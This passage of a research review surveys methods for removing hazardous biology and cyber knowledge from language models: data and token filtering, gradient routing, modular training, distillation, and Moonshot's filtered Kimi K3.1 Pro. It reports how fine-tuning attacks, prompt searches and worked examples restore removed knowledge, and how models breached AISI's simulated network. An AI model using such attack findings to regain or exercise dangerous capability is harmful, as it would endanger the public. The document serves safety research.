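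The filtered models scored about ten points above guessing on the robust multiple-choice questions. They may have kept some relevant knowledge, or the options may contain clues that the researchers didn't catch. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to explain the drop from 43%, since training the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises raised each model's score by about two points.

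On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the model trained with the strong filter scored 40%. Li and colleagues' unlearned models scored lower, at 31% to 34%, although they started with more knowledge. They had apparently lost even the ability to use clues in the answer options, which looks more like damage to the models' general abilities than a lack of knowledge. The models are so different, though, that this comparison is only suggestive.

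Filtering was more resistant than circuit breaking to an automated search for prompt strings that draw out correct answers, but less resistant to prompts containing 16 worked examples. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resistant to the worked examples too.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the weights by fine-tuning each model on two passes through WMDP's biology forget set. This took 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two processors. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking.

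A model that "resisted" the attack may still have regained some knowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, write that an attacker can recover the lost performance within the same 10,000 steps, for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues also report results for this attack at only one learning rate. When Rosati and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for the attacker, the filtered model lasted only five or six times as long as models treated with RMU or circuit breaking. That is a smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two set-ups differ.

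O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on harmless text from Wikipedia for a similar number of steps. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't rise. Ordinary further training can undo unlearning, but it seems safe for a filtered model as long as the new data is also free of the hazardous material. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on papers about infectious disease, for example, might teach it some of what the filter had kept out.

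### Why missing knowledge takes longer to restore

Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, think that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. The model behaves differently, but the abilities are still there, and a little more fine-tuning brings them back. Most unlearning is fine-tuning of this kind. If a model never learned the hazardous material, it has no hidden ability to recover, so an attacker has to teach the model that material.

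If a model was never trained on any of Deeb and Roger's door codes, teaching it eight of them gives the attacker only those eight. To restore knowledge to a filtered model, an attacker therefore needs material covering all of that knowledge, except what the model can infer. O'Brien and colleagues had such material for their attack, because the forget set includes papers that the WMDP writers used as sources for their questions.

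O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand at little extra cost. Good data is harder to get. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and datasets, and collecting truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This argument is plausible but untested, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects how much a model learns from it.

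They also tried teaching filtered models false facts, in addition to withholding true ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but would still look plausible to a layperson. The other replaced the content with scrambled school-level cell biology, so that anthrax, a bacterium, became a virus. They mixed these texts into the models' annealing data.

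The false texts slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice questions. They gave no benefit on the other tests and often raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the texts, though wrong, made the models more familiar with biology and so better at guessing from clues. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account that a model could learn.

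### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. An article about growing lettuce in water may mention *E. coli* only once, in a sentence on food safety. Keeping such documents also carries some risk, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the fragments. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous capability, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and the rest of biology as the neighbouring knowledge to keep. They tested two ways of filtering a token:

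- With *loss masking*, the model reads the medical token as part of the text, but training never adjusts the weights to predict it.
- With *removal*, a blank placeholder also takes the token's place, so the model doesn't read it at all.

Either way, someone has to label the tokens, and a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford began with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features in an existing model and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens that showed weaker signs of the same topic, so that the label covered a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so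 they labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier, which reads the text on both sides of each token.

They measured the effect as a slowdown in computing. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computing $C$, predicts medical text with an average error $L$. If an unfiltered model needs only $C_0(L)$ to get down to the same error, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

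For the largest model, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times and token removal more than 7,000 times. The model with tokens removed was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The exact figure for token removal deserves some caution because it seems to rely on a trend line extended well past the models actually trained. Judging by the model sizes, the largest run used only roughly 900 times the computing of the smallest. Still, the slowdown grew with every increase in model size for both kinds of filtering, which is encouraging for a developer that plans to train a much larger model.

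The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Rathi and Radford report that models with token filtering gave answers to common health questions that were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One of these models answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers, using the best learning rate for the attacker each time, and compared them with a model treated with RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* also used document filtering, so the 1.5 figure is another reason to doubt that filtering documents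 always has a tenfold advantage over unlearning. But the two experiments differ in subject, model size and measure, and nobody has yet tested token removal on WMDP's subjects at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*.

It is also unclear how model size affects recovery. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models.

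In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression by repeatedly interrupting pretraining on filtered data to apply gradient ascent to medical text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If filtered models were hard to retrain only because they lacked the knowledge, adding suppression should have made little difference. The result suggests that a developer can also make the weights themselves slow to learn a subject. Rosati and colleagues' proof that a well-informed attacker can get around defences that slow training might apply here too.

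A developer may also want a filtered model to recognise hazardous questions and refuse them. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, success depended on the filtering method. When trained to refuse health questions and answer everything else, the token-removal models refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests, despite knowing less about medicine. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to train one to discuss the first and refuse the second.

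Filtering can also produce the two versions that Li and colleagues proposed, one for the public and one for approved users. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train the filtered model first, then continue training a copy on the excluded material. They found that most of the filter's effect appears early in training, and infer that restoring the knowledge would take the developer fairly little compute but would still take an attacker a lot.

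### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a test at Anthropic of filtering out harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and they removed documents above a threshold. They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples.

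The researchers first compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given instructions describing what to look for, did best, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running Claude on the whole dataset would have cost too much, so they tried the small model alone and with Claude as a second check.

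The small model worked better alone than with the second check. Filtering with it lowered the trained model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, writing, code or mathematics. With the second check added, the trained model scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Claude had done well. A regulator should therefore not accept a classifier's accuracy as a substitute for testing the model trained on its output.

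Chen and colleagues describe the drop as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the score above guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, leaving two-thirds of an already small amount of knowledge. The study didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge that was removed. It also reported a single score for all the weapons, so it doesn't show whether filtering works for chemistry.

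### Errors in the filter and gaps in the tests

All these filters make mistakes. In a test that included web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The material removed from their annealing data included a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may explain why it also removed translation exercises.

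Wrongly removing a page about basketball does little damage, but the 2% of hazardous material that the filter misses could matter more. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that the first few errors weakened the filter the most. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat impairs everything else the model learns. Rathi and Radford also warn that, although filtering has worked better on larger models, this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

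Labelling may become harder too. Rathi and Radford relied on models far more capable than the ones they were training to decide what counted as medicine. A developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to label its data.

None of the experiments came close to that scale. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on WMDP biology. It reached 53%, compared with 72% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. The studies measured knowledge through exam questions, short answers and text prediction, and none tested whether a filtered model could plan an experiment or carry out a long task. *Deep Ignorance* covers only biology, and none of the four experiments on language models tested filtering against cyber attacks.

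Filtering may also be unsuitable when the halt concerns a model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model whose makers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered version, and it was more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as obeying harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Chen and colleagues, however, suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers, to make a model less able to do so, but they haven't tried it.

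Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's filter at present. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged whether it had worked.

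## Building a model whose hazardous knowledge can be taken out

Filters let some hazardous text through, and approved users need a second model that has read the excluded material. Some researchers have tried to solve both problems by letting the model read everything but training it so that what it learns from hazardous text collects in a part of the network that the developer can delete. One training run then produces both a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else, which Maiwald and colleagues cite as an advantage over filtering. In the door-code example, the caretaker would use the full model, and visitors would use the same model without the part that holds the code.

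### Gradient routing

After each batch of text, a training program computes the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Ordinarily any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed masking the gradient so that chosen text changes only chosen parts of the network. To remove knowledge, they used three steps:

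1. Expand. Add new neurons, the small units that make up a layer, to some of the model's layers.
2. Route. Train the model from scratch. On text from the forget set, reduce or even reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of it.
3. Ablate. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tried this method on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. Stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total, stood in for hazardous data. When only some of these stories were labeled, the method removed the topic better than data filtering did. They report that it also worked on a model with 700 million weights.

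Routing can beat filtering even when both rely on the same incomplete labels, which Cloud and colleagues explain by an effect they call *absorption*. Once labelled text has built up useful knowledge in the reserved part of the network, similar text without a label seems to use that part too, and so mostly changes the weights there. With filtering, a document that the labels miss changes weights throughout the network. In another experiment, they trained a model so that whatever it learned from predicting the word "California" affected a single number in its activations. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed there.

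### Selective gradient masking

To compute a gradient, the program passes an error signal backwards through the layers. Cloud and colleagues blocked this signal at certain neurons, which also distorted the updates to other weights, and some weights outside the reserved part could still learn from the forget set. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead computed the full gradient and then set it to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. They sorted the training text into three groups:

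| Text | Reserved part while the model reads | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled harmless | Off | Everything else |
| Uncertain | On | All |

Switching off the reserved part for some of the harmless text teaches the rest of the network to work without it.

Shilov and colleagues first tested how the method copes with bad labels. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much got through, they asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to become equally good at it. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the result was

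$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{144{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.7\%$$

With filtering, the leakage would be 100% by definition. The measured leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

A fifth is a high miss rate, since O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist missed only about 2% of unwanted documents. Shilov and colleagues also ran a test with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled. Masking still removed more Spanish than filtering did, but the masked model's English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

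In their more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. Labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier and covered whole articles, so biology inside an article on medicine went unlabelled. The table compares masking with two filters. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could do equally well with 38% less computing. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needed to restore the model's knowledge of biology to that of an unfiltered model.

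| Method | Penalty, biology | Penalty, related subjects | Penalty, general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The related subjects were medicine, chemistry and earth science. The filters improved general knowledge because the training time they freed went to other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of the related subjects than the broad filter did, with a modest loss elsewhere.

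A model treated with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, a seventh as many as the masked model needed. The attack on the masked model used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the biology in the entire training set, so the attacker was close to teaching the subject again. The masked model might have relearned slowly because it was weaker overall, so Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. In that comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles, but it relearned faster at first, apparently because some of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

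The version for trusted users, which is the masked model before deletion, is the bigger disappointment. Its penalty in biology was 85%, so it was about as good as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The reserved part was evidently too small to learn much biology on its own. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged it and let biology text change some of the shared weights, the full version's penalty fell to 30%. However, the reduced version's penalty after deletion was 88%, so it kept more biology than the filtered models did. A developer therefore has to choose how much to favour one version over the other.

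### Separate modules for separate subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every layer, alongside a large core that is always on. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

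where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. With four modules there are 16 possible combinations, so a developer could give a network defender the cybersecurity module without the virology one.

Virology text always trains the virology module, and with some probability it trains the core as well. This probability controls the same trade-off that Shilov and colleagues faced. Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off with a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that gives the same error. In a test on children's stories, raising the probability from 0 to 1 improved the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics the model was meant to keep. But it also raised the ratio after a fine-tuning attack from 0.78 to 0.97 on topics the model was meant to lose. They chose probabilities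 between 0.3 and 0.5.

The next table gives compute ratios for models with 26 million weights trained on those stories. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uninformative guesses on the forget set. The "adapters" row refers to a simpler alternative to GRAM. With adapters, the developer first trains a filtered model, then adds a small set of extra weights for each excluded topic.

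| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did almost exactly as well as filtering, and the attack undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The ratios for removed topics look high even for filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with any topic.

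They then trained models on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. At 800 million weights, GRAM again roughly matched filtering, as did adapters. GRAM did better than adapters when several subjects were switched on together or when labels were missing. With half the labels missing, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, but its general ability was slightly lower (0.96, against 0.99 for filtering). A developer with good labels and only one subject to remove would have less reason to prefer GRAM to adapters.

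Roland and colleagues trained models of up to five billion weights, with a single run at each of the two largest sizes. As the models grew, filtering reduced their performance on the removed subjects by more and more but hardly affected the others, and GRAM followed the same trend. At five billion weights, the virology result for a model meant to keep that subject was unexpectedly high. They attribute this to a change in their training procedure at that size.

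Roland and colleagues' evidence on relearning is weaker than Shilov and colleagues'. Roland and colleagues didn't count the steps to full recovery. Their attacker had about half a million tokens on each removed subject, could train on them up to 200 times, and used one learning rate. Rosati and colleagues' results show how misleading a single learning rate can be. The attacker's sample also stayed the same size as the models grew. It was 1.3% of the text on a subject at 800 million weights, but only about 0.2% at five billion, so larger models would have looked harder to attack even if they weren't. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtering.

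How much computing GRAM saves also depends on how many versions of the model a developer wants. Roland and colleagues compare one GRAM run with five filtered models and count a fivefold saving. If a resumption condition required only a full model and a reduced one, ordinary training would take two runs, so the saving would be at most twofold.

If a halt concerned a subject with its own module, the developer could switch the module off and ask for a new test almost at once. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training starts, and a module for virology wouldn't help if the tests found an unexpected skill in chemistry. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to reinforcement learning, where a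 model learns from rewards. It uses a model of 135 million weights, with removable neurons in every layer, and targets unwanted behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge.

### Copying a suppressed model

Selective gradient masking and GRAM, like filtering, have to be in place from the start of training, so they can't be applied to a model that has already been halted. Shilov and colleagues mention a method by Schoepf and colleagues that moves unwanted knowledge into new neurons after training. The main option for a developer with a finished model is *distillation*, which means training a new model, the student, to match the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Developers already do this to make models that are cheaper to run.

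In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested why unlearning fails. They trained two models with 100 million weights each, one on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so the copying had not fully removed its knowledge of Korean. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

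A halted developer has no such clean teacher, so Lee and colleagues tried using the suppressed model as the teacher instead. They applied unlearning to the bilingual model and trained a fresh student to copy the result. The student saw Korean text too, but the teacher's predictions for it were useless, so the student could learn little Korean from them. They repeated this with RMU, MaxEnt and a gradient-difference method, and on a second task that involved keeping addition and subtraction but removing multiplication and division. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some students came close to a model trained on filtered data. The weakest student in arithmetic had an RMU teacher, which scored only 62% on the skills it was meant to keep and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

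Training a student from random weights is expensive. To cut the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model only partly and then repaired it by distillation. They call this UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), and the damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the student starts from scratch. A higher $\alpha$ made the model harder to retrain, but the repair took longer.

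At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering has to sort all of it. Needing fewer labels doesn't save much compute, given that O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the compute of a training run, but it would help if good labels were scarce. The drawback is that the student model depends on how well the unlearning worked.

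The results were less impressive on WMDP. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, and set $\alpha$ to only 0.25. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity. But the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance. They attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. That explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it with a longer run.

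There are no known results for any of these methods at frontier scale. If the figure from the small models holds, distilling a halted frontier model would take roughly 60% to 80% of the compute of a new pretraining run. The developer would also need the same exemption from the halt as for filtering.

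## Whether hazardous skill can be separated from general ability

Whether a developer can remove a hazardous capability and keep the model's general ability depends largely on what the capability consists of. Korean, multiplication and stories about trees are convenient targets for removal because researchers can identify the text that teaches them. It is harder to identify the text that teaches a model to break into a computer.

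### Facts, procedures and reasoning

A model's hazardous capability can consist of specific facts, learned procedures, or general reasoning applied to a dangerous end, and a serious attack would probably draw on all three. A thief trying to enter a locked building could use any of them. He may know the door code, which is a specific fact, or how to pick locks, which is a procedure learned through practice. If he knows neither, he can use general reasoning: he watches the building for a few days, notices that a delivery driver props the back door open every morning, and walks in behind her.

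Facts are the easiest to remove, because a model usually can't infer them if they are missing from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering removed much of the models' knowledge of hazardous biology and hardly changed their general scores.

Procedures are harder to remove, because a model can learn the same one from many sources. A programmer who wants to fix a crash and a hacker who wants to exploit it both begin by working out which input makes the program misuse its memory. Lee and colleagues did remove multiplication from a small model that could still add, but in arithmetic anyone can tell which examples to label. A model that can add could also multiply by adding the same number repeatedly. A small model is unlikely to work that out, but a frontier model with room to write down its steps surely would.

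General reasoning is the least promising target for removal. A model forms a guess, tests it and tries again in much the same way whether it is repairing a web page or attacking a bank, so there is no separate body of dangerous reasoning to filter out. A developer could weaken the model's reasoning in general, but releasing a smaller model would do much the same. Removal experiments have mostly measured factual knowledge, so this ranking of procedures and reasoning is partly inference.

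### How the domains differ

Biology depends on specialised facts. Nobody can deduce which mutation helps a virus grow in cell culture, because someone had to do the experiment and publish the result. That makes biology a good subject for filtering. Biological work also takes laboratory skill, and a language model can only describe the steps. A filtered model might still help a novice work out why an experiment failed, which takes procedures and reasoning as well as facts.

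Cyber attacks depend much more on programming and persistence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the two separately. Its narrow tasks cover specific cyber skills at four levels of difficulty. Its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

One of these ranges provides the best evidence on reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without planting a route for attackers. The model had to take over the Windows machines in the company's research network by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. It received only that objective. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, both general-purpose models, succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

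AISI reports that the two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. The models also relied on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. A filter could hardly remove those subjects without ruining the model for ordinary software engineers.

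The result has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. More importantly for removal, neither model was filtered. Their success shows that reasoning played a large part in the attack, but a model with the same reasoning and less knowledge of security might have failed.

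Published techniques also seem to contribute to hazardous skill. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how an earlier open model turned partial access to a system into complete attacks. It adapted public exploit techniques to unfamiliar environments, built its own tools and worked out why its attempts had failed. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In Irregular's account, a developer could try to withhold the exploit techniques, but adapting them, building tools and diagnosing failures are ordinary engineering.

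There is almost no evidence on chemistry, since the studies of weapons knowledge either left it out or combined it with other subjects. The recipe for a nerve agent is a specific fact, which should make it easier to remove. But chemists plan syntheses using general rules about how substances react, and a model that kept those rules might reconstruct part of a missing recipe. Until someone tests this, regulators have no grounds for assuming that findings from biology apply to chemistry.

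### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative case at full scale is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI launched it in October 2026 and published the weights for anyone to download on 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is its earlier Kimi K3 with far more *post-training* (the training that follows pretraining), much of it reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

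*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the text for *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises in simulated environments and earns rewards. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

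It then compared the result with an unfiltered twin, a version trained without those cuts. The test, called xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. A model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. It has three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

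| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered twin | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 90.5% to 81.0%, a drop of about a tenth, and doubled the share that failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The success figures suit someone worried about the attacks that still work, and the failure figures suit someone counting the attacks that the filter prevented.

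A third comparison is more informative about separability. The unfiltered twin gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3. The released model, trained without the security material that Moonshot had identified and removed, gained 47.7 points, about five-sixths as much.

In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reads the case as a sign that filtering slows gains in hacking skill but doesn't stop them while general coding keeps improving. This is probably right, but the comparison can't prove it, because what remained has two possible sources besides general coding practice. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already finished pretraining and could solve a third of the tasks. The filter could keep K3.1 Pro from learning more about security, but it couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Some security material may also have slipped through.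 Maier points out that the launch post gives no details of the training data, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the removal was.

Maier also writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true of Moonshot's intentions, but reinforcement learning on security tasks directly rewards a model for security work, so the twin's 90.5% did not arise purely by accident. The released model's 81.0% is better evidence that hacking skill can grow without training aimed at it.

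These figures come from Moonshot, and no one outside the company had verified them at launch. Outsiders can now test the released model, but the 9.5-point difference is harder to check because doing so would also require the unfiltered version.

### Whether hacking skill follows general skill

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, evaluated both Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's results, which show where the extra training had an effect.

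| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Software security | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index | Security overall | 41% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 23% | 25% |

The model improved greatly at computer tasks but only slightly at answering hard questions. Its security scores rose along with its scores on computer tasks, even though Moonshot had withheld security material. This fits the view that hacking depends heavily on the ability to keep going through a long task, notice what went wrong and correct it. Moonshot's launch post gives a harmless example of this ability. While building a simulation of a walking human, the model found that adjusting the rewards didn't improve the arm movements, so it stopped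 and ran separate experiments on the simulator. This resembles what AISI saw in Zero Energy.

There is some evidence on the other side. In Moonshot's own comparison, which ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces, K3.1 Pro almost matches Claude Opus 5.5 on ordinary command-line tasks but trails it on two tests of writing exploits. Perhaps the filter left general coding intact and held back hacking, as Moonshot intended. Here are the five models that have scores on all the tests concerned:

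| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 68.1 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 38.1 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 8.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

The second column of scores weakens that explanation. The five models rank in the same order on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific computing, as they do on both exploit tests. K3.1 Pro is well behind Opus 5.5 there too, and Moonshot had no reason to filter out scientific computing. K3.1 Pro's lower exploit scores may simply reflect a weakness at harder technical work. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only five models, the full comparison includes dozens of tests, and Moonshot collected the scores from different sources. The closed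 models also ran with fallbacks to other models, which may have lowered some of their exploit scores.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the predecessor, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained to copy another model that helps with code but declines to hack could plausibly end up better at coding than at hacking, which would be a kind of separation. But K3 also scored only 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it may have been weak at long computer tasks in general.

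It is also unclear how much the filter reduced the model's general ability. The released model scored 55 on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, fourth among 215 models, so removing the security material clearly didn't severely weaken it. But Moonshot's table has no column for the unfiltered twin, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter lowered general scores by several points or not at all.

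### What honest users lose

Hazardous knowledge usually has legitimate users. WMDP's sample question about how poliovirus adapts to cell culture would interest people who make polio vaccine, because they grow the virus in cultured cells. Li and colleagues note that knowing attackers' tactics helps security staff find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Removing such knowledge would also hurt students and junior staff, judging by RMU's effect on introductory subjects.

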